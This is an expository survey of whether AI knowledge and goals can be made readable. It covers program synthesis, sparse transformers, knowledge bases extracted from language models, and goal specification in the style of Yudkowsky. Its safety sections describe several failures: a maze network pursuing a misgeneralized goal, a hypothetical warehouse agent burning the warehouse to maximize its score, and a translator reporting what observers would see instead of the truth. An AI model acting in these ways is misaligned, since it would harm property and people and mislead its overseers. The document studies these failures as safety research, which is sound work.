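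Another commenter thought the important difference was whether people design each piece for a job they understand or train everything together. Designing the pieces separately might let a system grow larger before it became dangerous, though it might perform much worse. But this commenter agreed that a Bayes net that learns its content differs from a neural network only in degree.

Byrnes compared systems by how many unlabeled numbers they contain. He thought the difference between 5 and 5,000 matters, but the difference between a trillion and a quadrillion does not. In a later exchange, someone reminded him that networks use waves to add numbers on a clock, while a programmer would write one obvious line of code. Byrnes replied that the line has no unlabeled numbers, and that no AGI could do a real task that way. He suggested comparing an image classifier with 100 million weights to 5 million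 lines of Python with a million meaningless variable names. He thought the Python would be only slightly easier to read.

Programmers maintain the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, which is several times longer than that. But its variables have meaningful names, and the people who wrote it left comments and can answer questions. In Byrnes's example, the missing names are at least as much of an obstacle as the length, so readability would depend heavily on whether a learning system could produce good names.

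### Learned programs

Program synthesis is learning that produces a program in a symbolic language instead of a set of weights. One commenter on Wentworth's post works on probabilistic programming, a related field in which programs describe uncertain processes. The commenter distinguished whether a person can follow a program's structure from whether its variables have informative names.

The commenter was optimistic about structure, because researchers choose the building blocks the computer uses to assemble programs. In one project, the blocks were pen strokes and the programs drew handwritten characters. In another, the blocks were patterns over time, such as a trend, a cycle or a sudden change. If the learned program for monthly sales is "linear trend + 12-month cycle", a reader learns something about the sales without studying any weights. As for names, researchers had begun using language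 models to rename the variables in deliberately obscured code, and the commenter expected this to work for learned programs too.

Byrnes was replying to this commenter when he raised his doubts about scaling up from handwritten characters to the whole world. He also asked how anyone would put English labels on the hunches that the physicist Edward Witten uses in mathematics or that Martin Luther King Jr. used in writing a speech.

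The commenter also thought that readable programs might be somewhat worse at recognizing low-level visual patterns, but perhaps not at describing how the parts of a chair fit together. Many everyday facts involve both kinds of knowledge. "Tires are usually black" is easy to write into a program, but to recognize a tire, the program would need many small visual cues that have no names.

A program synthesis researcher in the same discussion objected that the skeptics had no real systems in mind. The researcher pointed to work that approximates trained models with decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions, and to a system called Deep3, said to match the best character-by-character language models of its day. Another reader asked whether a decision tree that imitated GPT-3 would be readable. Anyone could trace an answer back through the tree, but would struggle to predict the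 tree's answer to a new question without running it. The researcher considered the ability to trace answers a victory in itself and said the same complaint applied to any large piece of software, and it did apply to Cyc.

### Where a short model is enough

Readable models often do as well as neural networks when the data come as a table of meaningful quantities. In 2019, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for using readable models in high-stakes decisions, instead of using black boxes and trying to explain them afterward. She wrote that complex methods often have no significant advantage over much simpler ones when the data have well-chosen features, such as age or number of previous convictions.

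One of her examples predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It has three rules, based on age, sex and prior offenses, and is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial scoring system that American courts have used. A defendant can check whether the rules were applied correctly and argue against any of them.

Rudin's evidence weakens the common belief that making a model readable always makes it less accurate, but such a model learns from features that people have already chosen and measured, such as the number of prior offenses. Raw text and photographs don't come with these features. Rudin has also worked on image networks that explain a classification by pointing to similar parts of known examples. Such a network can show which part of a bird it compared with which photograph, but the comparison still uses learned weights.

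### How much of the difficulty comes from the world?

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* makes a broader case against looking for a replacement for neural networks. All known general intelligence, in people and animals, comes from huge numbers of simple connected units, and neural networks outperformed hand-written programs as soon as large networks became practical. 1a3orn considers matrices on a computer the easiest system of connected units to study. Brains are harder because signals arrive at different times and even the strength of one connection is hard to measure.

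1a3orn argues that the difficulty comes from the subject matter. People can write about anything that exists, used to exist, might exist or could not exist, and any system that predicts their writing well, whatever its form, has to represent all of this. The essay compares people who talk of inscrutable matrices to an astronomer in 1600 who gives up on Tycho Brahe's enormous tables of planetary positions. Johannes Kepler used those tables to discover his laws of planetary motion.

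Kepler's success also suggests a reply to 1a3orn, who thinks a readable equivalent of a neural network probably does not exist. Kepler replaced the tables with three short laws, which anyone who wanted to understand the planets would rather read. If researchers fully explained a neural network, someone could write their explanation as a program, and that program would be the readable equivalent. The essay cites successes in interpretability to show that matrices are not hopeless, but each success is also evidence that a more readable form is possible, as with modular addition, where that form is a single line.

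The reply doesn't provide a way to obtain the readable form without first training a network, and that form could still be long. English prose carries roughly one bit per letter, so writing out the 16 billion bits estimated earlier for a model with 8 billion weights would take about 30,000 books of 500,000 letters each.

### Why size alone does not make knowledge illegible

Thirty thousand books would fit in a town library. English Wikipedia is longer than that, but people can still find its article on tires and understand it without reading the one on balloons. This example is the best objection to the complexity-of-the-world argument because it disputes only that huge things are inscrutable, not that world knowledge is huge.

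How hard learned knowledge is to read depends on how many other entries a reader needs in order to understand one. If each entry depends on five others, understanding one takes the same work however many entries there are. If any entry can change the meaning of any other, an encyclopedia of 7 million articles has about 24 trillion pairs to check. Encyclopedias are close to the first case because their writers divided the material into articles for human readers.

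But an encyclopedia doesn't draw new conclusions from its entries, whereas Cyc combined assertions that were each easy to read and reached conclusions that surprised its builders. The objection therefore shows that a large store of knowledge can be readable, but not that people could predict a system that reasons from it.

### A plan for a readable world-model

Thane Ruthenis, an independent AI safety researcher, wants to build a system that learns about the world but is structured like an encyclopedia. In *Research Agenda* (2025), he proposes to synthesize a standalone world-model, a store of knowledge with no goals of its own, written in a symbolic language. Reading it would be like learning a vast codebase and a new physics textbook together, which is hard but familiar work. Any learning process would do, including neural networks, as long as its output is symbolic. He does not propose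 to use symbolic learning methods, which he agrees have failed.

His main tool is compression. Suppose a dataset lists the colors of 4,000 tires, of which all but 40 are black. At 3.46 bits per color, the list takes about 13,800 bits. A shorter description would state once that tires are black and then list the exceptions. Each exception takes about 12 bits to identify the tire and 3 more for its color, so the 40 exceptions take about 600 bits, and the rule adds perhaps 100. A program that searches for the shortest description would therefore discover that tires are generally black.

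Ruthenis expects the shortest description of a large enough dataset to be a hierarchy of concepts, each simple to define using earlier ones. To keep the description readable, he would measure its length when written in a language people already understand, such as Python. A neural network written in Python would need a separate number for every weight, so he thinks a search for the shortest description would avoid it. He argues that such a hierarchy must exist because people already have one. They understand an economy or a body by dividing it into parts small enough to think about.

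Critics have attacked nearly every step of this plan. One argued that people cannot read their own world-models, because they speak grammatically without being able to state the rules, and scientists rely on judgment they cannot explain. Ruthenis replied that people can still consciously use an enormous number of concepts, such as cats and trees. The critic guessed, with great uncertainty, that making a system readable in this way would set it back by about four generations of GPT.

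Another objection is that the shortest description of the world may leave out concepts like "tire". If the basic laws of physics are simple, those laws and the starting state of the universe determine everything else, and adding such a concept only makes the description longer. Compression would favor these concepts only when data are incomplete or computing time is limited, as they are for people. Another critic observed that the shortest Python programs are sometimes the hardest to understand. Ruthenis himself expects to find some of the tricks that programmers use to save characters.

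A commenter who works on program induction, another name for program synthesis, said the plan needed a revolution in that field or even a complete solution to its central problem. The field had used neural networks and hierarchies of concepts for years, and the commenter could not see what Ruthenis would add. Ruthenis answered that he would draw on other theory, but preferred to explain his advantages in private. Byrnes thought a good world-model would need an agent with wishes to decide what is worth learning, since someone could study the wrinkles in shirts forever. Ruthenis suggested that people could decide this by choosing the data.

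When someone cited Legg's theorem against him, he replied that people can use Wikipedia despite its complexity. This is a good answer, but he divides the work into three problems and considers only one of them theoretically well developed. He describes another as almost untouched. He hoped to finish in three to five years, and so far the plan has not produced a world-model that anyone could try to read.

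### Networks with most weights set to zero

Researchers can also try to make neural networks themselves more readable. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights had to be zero. After each training step, their code kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections and could not easily do many jobs at once.

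The team trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, the team looked for the smallest circuit that could do it while the rest of the network was held at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that had the same overall loss but no such limit on their weights.

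The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another indicates whether it is single or double. Attention then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text. Removing only circuits like this one made the models do much worse on the tasks.

Another circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text to determine whether a list should close with one bracket or two. In ten tokens, two open brackets give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a cutoff between them works. In 40 tokens, two brackets give only 0.05, which is below the cutoff, so the model should close a nested list with only one bracket. Gao and colleagues found that it did make this error on long lists. Dense models of similar ability made it too, so reading the circuit had revealed a weakness in ordinary networks as well.

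A larger network is not always harder to read. When the team enlarged a network but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, it became more capable and easier to interpret. But they have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. At that ratio, the $2.75 million cost estimate for Olmo 3 would rise to between $275 million and $2.75 billion.

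Gao and colleagues explained three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. At that rate, a million circuits would take one person about 4,000 working years. They expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, and hope instead to build readable models up to about the level of GPT-3. They also tried linking a sparse model to an existing dense one. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark.

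A circuit explains one task, but the same weight may matter elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for a short rule that describes when a single weight matters in any text. They removed the weight, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model propose rules for those places. One weight mattered around words like "called" and "shouted". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and calculated

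recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight partly restored − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss).

Suppose the normal loss is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. If restoring the weight where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.002, the recovery is 0.8, because 80% of the increase has been undone. The weight was also restored only where the rule did *not* apply, which should help very little. If this gives a loss of 2.009, the recovery is 0.1. A rule passed if the first recovery was at least 0.75, the second was at most 0.25, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

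Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled nonzero weights from one of OpenAI's sparse models, and about 15 percent passed reliably on text that hadn't been used to choose the rules. The figure was 9.6 percent for another sparse model, 1.5 percent for a dense model of the same design and 0.4 percent for a small standard language model. Sparse training therefore made a clear difference, but most nonzero weights still had no short description. The rules also show only where a weight matters, not what it contributes there.

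### Knowledge bases drawn from language models

Another way to get readable knowledge out of a network is to question it directly. The GPTKB project's software asks a language model for facts about one subject, as triples such as "Vienna, instance of, city", then repeats this for each new person, place or thing in the answers. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) started with the engineer Vannevar Bush and, after ten rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had collected 100 million triples about 6.1 million subjects. The queries cost $14,136, or about a seventieth of a cent per triple, compared with roughly $7 per assertion in Cyc.

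In a manual check of 100 triples, 75 percent were correct and 14 percent were wrong. Checkers could not judge the rest, mostly because parts of them made no sense. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), which introduced the project, shows an entry that gives the cartoonist Jorge Cham an invented spouse. The entry for Vienna includes "capital: Austria", which makes sense only to a reader who already knows that Vienna is the city and Austria is the country.

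*GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) tries to remove such confusion by giving every subject an identifier and a short description. This separates Munich the city from *Munich* the film, and combines "New York City" with "The Big Apple". The new version has 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million subjects. People judged 94.5 percent of a sample of 200 triples true and 2 percent false. If the sample is typical, about 770,000 triples in the new version are false.

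An automatic judge rated 92.8 percent of triples true when it saw descriptions of their subjects, and 80 percent when it did not. This supports part of Wentworth's complaint about labels, since a name alone often does not determine what a statement is about. But a one-sentence description resolved much of this ambiguity, at least for subjects that already have names.

Individual entries thus stayed readable as the collection grew to tens of millions, and the newer version is more accurate, though smaller. Anyone can search the knowledge base with a single query instead of asking a model thousands of questions. However, it contains only the model's answers, not the process that produced them. The model might answer differently if a question were worded differently, and a triple like "tire, color, black" has no room for the word "usually". The knowledge base also can't write an essay or recognize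 a tire, so it catalogs only part of the network and can't replace it.

### World-models written as code

Unlike a catalog, a program can calculate what will happen next. In 2024 Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis of Cornell University built WorldCoder, an agent that learns the rules of its surroundings by having a language model write them in Python. The agent acts, and when the result differs from the program's prediction, it has the language model correct the program. It then uses the program to plan. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, one rule might be that a box moves if the player walks into it and the next square is empty. A person can read that rule and notice if it is wrong.

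Ellis and others extended the idea in 2025 with PoE-World, which they tested on the Atari games *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. It combines many short programs, each describing one regularity, and learns a weight for each program. Every program can stay short as the collection grows, but to predict the result, a reader has to consider how the programs and their weights interact.

These examples extend readable learned programs from handwritten characters to simple games. They don't yet answer Byrnes, because people wrote the rules of those games and the rules are short enough to recover, whereas no comparable program covers everyday life.

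The language model that writes the code is itself a neural network, and it already contains a lot of knowledge about boxes and walls. One forum commenter suggested accepting this and requiring an agent to keep its world-model in plain English, equations and code, so that only the knowledge inside the language model would be hard to inspect. Anyone could then correct a sentence like "tires are usually black" in the agent's notes, but the network would still have to interpret the agent's observations, as it would in a program that consults an encyclopedia.

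## Whether goals could be legible when the world-model is not

Some critics of neural networks never asked to read facts like "tires are usually black". Several people said so in August 2025, when Byrnes posted his dilemma about whether everyday knowledge should be written by hand or learned. They agreed that no programmer would write down the color of tires, but thought Yudkowsky might have wanted a known format for concepts, readable goals, or a way of building systems that makes their properties provable. These are guesses about his tweet, though his own writing supports parts of them.

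### A known format for concepts

One commenter imagined a learning algorithm that stores its knowledge as concepts in a documented format. People would know what a concept consists of and how the system uses it, even with a billion concepts. Similarly, a programmer can find a customer's record in an unfamiliar database because the database software defines what a record is and how searches work.

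Knowing the format partly answers Byrnes's objection to unlabeled causal graphs, because people could search for a concept by its structure instead of its name. To find tires, they could look for a round part that comes in fours on a common kind of larger object, touches the ground and wears out before the rest. The number of parts would help distinguish tires from steering wheels, which are also round but come one to a car.

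Yudkowsky suggested something similar on Arbital, a website where he explained problems in AI safety. In *Ontology identification problem*, he imagined a language of objects, causes and categories in which the best explanation of an AI's observations would already include diamonds, perhaps as category 803,844. Programmers would not need to know the number, because they could write a search for things with the structure of diamond and run it again whenever the model changed.

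Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes an AI that its builders constantly monitor and that is made from algorithms people understand, possibly "akin to deep learning". An unsigned reply below the article, apparently by Yudkowsky, adds that the AI's representation should be "reasonably transparent and known" so that people can follow its thoughts. If the reply is his, he did not object to learning itself, as long as people could follow what the system learned.

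Nobody has built a system that fills such a format with everyday knowledge. Cyc had a documented format, but people filled it by hand, and WorldCoder learned readable programs only for simple worlds. A commenter on *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argued that a readable AI should be possible in principle, because computers consist of huge numbers of simple, uniform transistors and people run understandable software on them. This is a fair reply to the claim that intelligence needs a mass of simple connected units, but it doesn't explain how to write the software.

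### Legible goals with unreadable beliefs

Another commenter thought most people would accept a world-model they couldn't understand if they could be confident that the system had the right values. This suggests dividing a system into three modules, for beliefs, goals and planning.

Consider an agent that manages a warehouse. Its goal module is one line of code, which sets the score to the number of usable tires in the warehouse on Friday. Its belief module is a large neural network that estimates the probability of each outcome of a plan. The planning module calculates

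expected score = Σ P(outcome | plan) × score(outcome)

for each plan, adding up over all the outcomes, and chooses the plan with the highest result.

Suppose ordering new tires leaves 100 usable tires if the truck arrives, which has a 90 percent chance, and 40 if it doesn't. The expected score is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94. Repairing old tires would leave 80 for certain, so the agent orders new ones. If news of a strike lowers the chance of delivery to 60 percent, ordering scores 76, and the agent switches to repairs. Anyone can understand the switch without reading the neural network. Engineers could also install a better belief module without changing the goal.

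Some commenters described a more ambitious version as Yudkowsky's original plan. A small team would write the AI's goals in code and prove that the AI would keep them while it rewrote the rest of itself. The proof would hold even though the final system might be inscrutable. The AI would have to prove that each new version of itself was safe to trust. This is difficult because Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An AI that relies on proofs in one system therefore cannot simply approve a successor that relies on the same system. Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute worked on this obstacle, but nobody has built an AI that carries out the plan.

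Game-playing programs have legible goals. AlphaZero's programmers wrote the rules of chess, including what counts as a win, so people know what it aims for even though they cannot read its network. One commenter pointed out that a language model, by contrast, mixes its knowledge and decision-making in one network, and that even concepts like "hypothesis" and "cause" are learned. No one knows how to detach the decision-making and connect it to another world-model.

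A readable goal also doesn't guarantee predictable behavior. If the belief module wrongly predicts that an insurer will deliver 1,000 tires by Friday after a fire, the warehouse agent will burn the warehouse down, even though its goal module is working as written.

### Finding tires in the world-model

The one-line goal leaves out the rule for counting tires. If the belief module represents each outcome as 10,000 unlabeled numbers, the goal module needs a rule that turns those numbers into a count of tires. In a learned world-model, somebody has to work out how those numbers represent tires. Chess programmers don't have this problem, because they designed the representation of the board and know which entry is the king.

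Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, simplified the problem as far as he could by asking how to specify an agent that would create as much diamond as possible, given an unrealistically large computer. Diamond seems easy to define, since it consists of carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms.

Arbital uses AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every program that could predict its observations, to explain the difficulty. One of these programs might predict the images from AIXI's webcam perfectly and contain a detailed model of the room. But there is no general rule for finding which part of an arbitrary program represents diamonds. The programmers know only what the program's output means, which is the predicted images. If they made images of diamonds the goal, the agent could achieve it by putting pictures of diamonds in front of the webcam.

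Suppose the programmers instead allow only models made of indivisible atoms, as in older physics. Each atom is an entry with a type number and a list of bonds, and carbon is type 6. The goal module can then measure diamond by counting the type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms. If experiments later reveal that atoms have parts, the agent has no way to represent a nucleus directly. Its simplest explanation would be that a gigantic computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the agent's webcam. People could still read the agent's goal, but it would try to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary universe outside that computer.

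This is an extreme example of what *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists. When the agent replaces that model, a goal defined in terms of the old one may no longer have a clear meaning, and the agent cannot plan until it is settled what the goal means in the new model. According to Arbital, the problem will probably appear long before an AI discovers new physics, because the AI could find a more efficient way to represent diamonds at any time.

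Translating a goal into a new model can also change what the goal covers. A diamond-making agent that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person once people know that minds depend on brain regions of various sizes. The warehouse agent might have to decide whether a retreaded tire, or a tire made into a swing, still counts as a tire. If an agent's goal is to protect people, its decision about who counts as a person determines who gets protection. The agent could ask its programmers, but it would first have to find them in its world-model.

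A critic in the comments on Arbital's article thought the problem came from trying to define diamonds by hand. A system could learn from observation what "programmer" or "diamond" refers to, and the same process could update that meaning when the system's model of physics changed. This seems plausible, since chemists kept the concept of carbon after they learned about nuclei. But it gives up much of the legibility that the separate goal module was supposed to provide, because the code would still contain the word "tire" but the word's meaning would be in learned weights.

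People could train a translator to read the count of tires from the world-model, but it might learn to report how many tires a person watching the cameras would count, rather than how many are in the warehouse. The two counts would match on every training example in which the cameras showed the truth. Preferring simpler translators might not help. A commenter on *Implications of automated ontology identification*, an essay about learning such translations from a limited set of human answers, suggested that a strict demand for simplicity could rule out the translator that reports the actual count, because it may have to translate from a very large and sophisticated AI.

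Planning makes small errors in the translator more dangerous. Suppose it misreads one plan in 10,000, reporting 1,000 tires for a warehouse that can hold only 200. A test on 100 random plans would have about a 1 percent chance of including such a plan. A planner that compares 50,000 plans has a chance of

1 − 0.9999<sup>50,000</sup> ≈ 0.993

of finding at least one, and it will choose that plan because of the error.

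### Byrnes on brain-like AI

Byrnes, who studies the brain's algorithms to work out how to make an AGI built on similar principles safe, doesn't expect a better data format to solve this problem. In his exchange about modular addition, he argued that AI already has the division his critic was asking for. People write the learning algorithm and the procedure that uses what the system has learned. Only the store of learned information contains unlabeled numbers, and it would still contain them if it were a Bayes net.

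He worries most that a system will come to treat something in its world-model as desirable when it should not. People cannot easily check for this, because they cannot read the world-model. The system will also meet situations unlike any in its training, and its concepts of what is desirable may extend to them in unintended ways.

A legible reward function does not prevent this. Suppose a programmer gives an agent a reward of 1 whenever it puts a tire on a rack, and every tire in training is black. The agent predicts the reward with

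value = w₁ × tire + w₂ × black,

where "tire" and "black" are each 1 or 0. If both weights start at 0, gradient descent always changes them equally, so they both end at 0.5. Every black tire has the correct value of 1. But a white tire and a lump of coal now both have a value of 0.5, although the reward function would give 1 for the tire and 0 for the coal. The reward function is correct and anyone can read it, but the agent has learned a different goal from it.

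Something similar happened with a network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in mazes. The cheese was always in or near the top right corner during training, and when they moved it, the network often went to the corner instead. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* cites later work on one such network as a hopeful sign. Researchers compared the network's activity in the same maze with and without cheese. When they subtracted the difference from its activity as it ran, it mostly stopped seeking cheese. They said this was the first thing they tried. So people can sometimes find and change a goal that nobody wrote in a separate module, at least in a network whose world contains little besides walls and cheese.

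Brains face the reference problem too. Genes cannot specify which neurons will represent a particular friend, but people seem to have innate social drives. Byrnes proposes an innate signal, which he calls the social attention reflex, that marks when someone is thinking of another person. On his account, inborn circuits respond to crude signs such as faces and voices, and these responses train another part of the brain to recognize thoughts about people, including absent people. An AI designer could likewise write a crude detector for people and use it to train a more general one. The crude detector might be legible, but the programmer would still have to test whether the trained one also responded to statues and cartoon characters.

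### A short algorithm for intelligence

Even a simple learning algorithm would not remove these difficulties if it becomes as complicated as any other system while it learns, as Wyeth expects in *Glass box learners want to be black box*. He argues from Legg's theorem on predictors and from compression. A file compressed as far as possible looks like random noise, because any remaining pattern would allow further compression. If understanding something means compressing it, a system that understood a great deal might look like noise from outside. This is suggestive, but it doesn't explain why today's networks are hard to read, because their weights are not close to fully compressed. Allen-Zhu and Li measured only about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight, while each weight takes up 16 or 32 bits.

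Wyeth also cites Blum's speedup theorem, which says that some problems have no fastest algorithm. For any program that solves such a problem, another is much faster on all but a finite number of inputs. Researchers might therefore never arrive at one perfect, finished algorithm to study. A commenter replied that the faster programs in the proof depend on tables of answers that no general method can compute. It is unclear whether anything similar happens with intelligence.

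Wyeth's argument about goals is more important for safety. He points out that a simple algorithm's goals may be no easier to understand than a complicated one's. The pretraining objective of a language model is known exactly, which is to lower the loss on the next token. But the trained model may pursue something else, as the maze network did, and Wyeth suspects that the simplest algorithms for intelligence would have this problem too. A complicated algorithm with the same objective might be about as safe as a simple one. He still thinks a deeper understanding could lead to much safer designs, because engineers could choose the objective more wisely.

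### Restricting how a system is built

Another commenter on Byrnes's post thought Yudkowsky's complaint was about the method of construction. To make something complex and secure, engineers limit themselves to methods that produce secure results, instead of building something arbitrary and trying to secure it afterward. The online *Resources for Chapter 2* of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly contrasts modern AIs with handcrafted software.

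The commenter illustrated the danger of arbitrary programs with the Collatz conjecture. Quanta Magazine explains the rule: start with any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, and multiply it by 3 and add 1 if it is odd. Starting from 7, this gives

7, 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. A program can apply the rule in a few lines, but nobody has proved that it always reaches 1. The commenter feared that a learned system might contain similar problems, and proposed using only methods that never produce them.

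Others objected that the commenter exaggerated in saying that people could not prove even minimal things about such programs. Mathematicians have proved that, for large enough n, at least n<sup>0.84</sup> of the numbers from 1 to n reach 1. Computers have also checked every starting number up to 2<sup>71</sup>, which shows that a program that accepts only starting numbers below 2<sup>64</sup> will always reach 1, as long as it can handle the larger numbers that come up along the way.

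Still, such problems appear without anyone designing them. Mathematicians who study the busy beaver problem want to know how long a simple computing machine of a given size can run before it stops. For machines with five internal states, the answer is 47,176,870 steps. For six states, they are stuck on a machine called Antihydra, which resembles the Collatz conjecture, according to Brubaker's *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*. Antihydra in effect starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 1.5, rounding down, to get 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It stops if the odd numbers ever become more than twice as numerous as the even ones. If odd and even numbers keep turning up about equally often, it will almost certainly run forever, but nobody can prove that it will.

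Engineers can avoid this problem by using a programming language in which every loop has a fixed number of repetitions, so that every program stops. They have also proved much stronger properties of ordinary software. In 2009, developers proved that the core of seL4, an operating system kernel, did what its specification required. The core had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took about 200,000. Nobody has done anything comparable for a system with broad everyday knowledge, and Byrnes doubts that such a proof would help much. He argues that people cannot prove what an AGI will do in the real world, because the real world is not part of the formal system used for the proof. To prove that an agent never harms a person, for example, they would have to define "harm" and "person" in terms of the agent's world-model.

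### Failures that known code can rule out

Some guarantees don't require anyone to find where the world-model represents people or tires. A commenter on *Glass box learners want to be black box* gave the example of Pascal's mugging, in which someone gets an agent to do almost anything by promising a huge reward. Suppose a stranger promises the warehouse agent 10<sup>20</sup> tires if it opens the gates at night. Even if the belief module gives this a probability of only 10<sup>−12</sup>, the expected gain is 10<sup>8</sup> tires, far more than any ordinary plan would yield.

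The programmers could prevent this with a rule in the planning module. For any n above a million, it could limit the probability of gaining n tires to at most 1/n². The promise would then add at most

10<sup>20</sup> × 10<sup>−40</sup> = 10<sup>−20</sup>

tires to the expected score. The limit works whatever the belief module has learned, because it applies to the numbers that pass between the modules. A reader could confirm it from the source code alone. The limit would not stop the agent from burning down the warehouse for 1,000 tires, which is well below a million.

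The training code for a neural network already guarantees a few properties of the trained model. A standard transformer performs a fixed number of operations for each token at a given context length, so every prediction finishes, and the softmax function ensures that the model's probabilities add up to 1. Neither guarantee covers how the model might act if it were given control of something, such as a warehouse.

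In his exchange with Byrnes, the critic hoped that engineers could set more useful limits on a system if they knew how it planned. Engineers who understand tree search, for example, know what it means to limit how many steps ahead a system plans, but it is harder to interpret the effect of giving a black box less computing time. Byrnes replied that nobody knows how many steps a dangerous plan needs, and that it might need fewer than the plan people want, just as burning down a warehouse takes fewer steps than repairing 80 tires.
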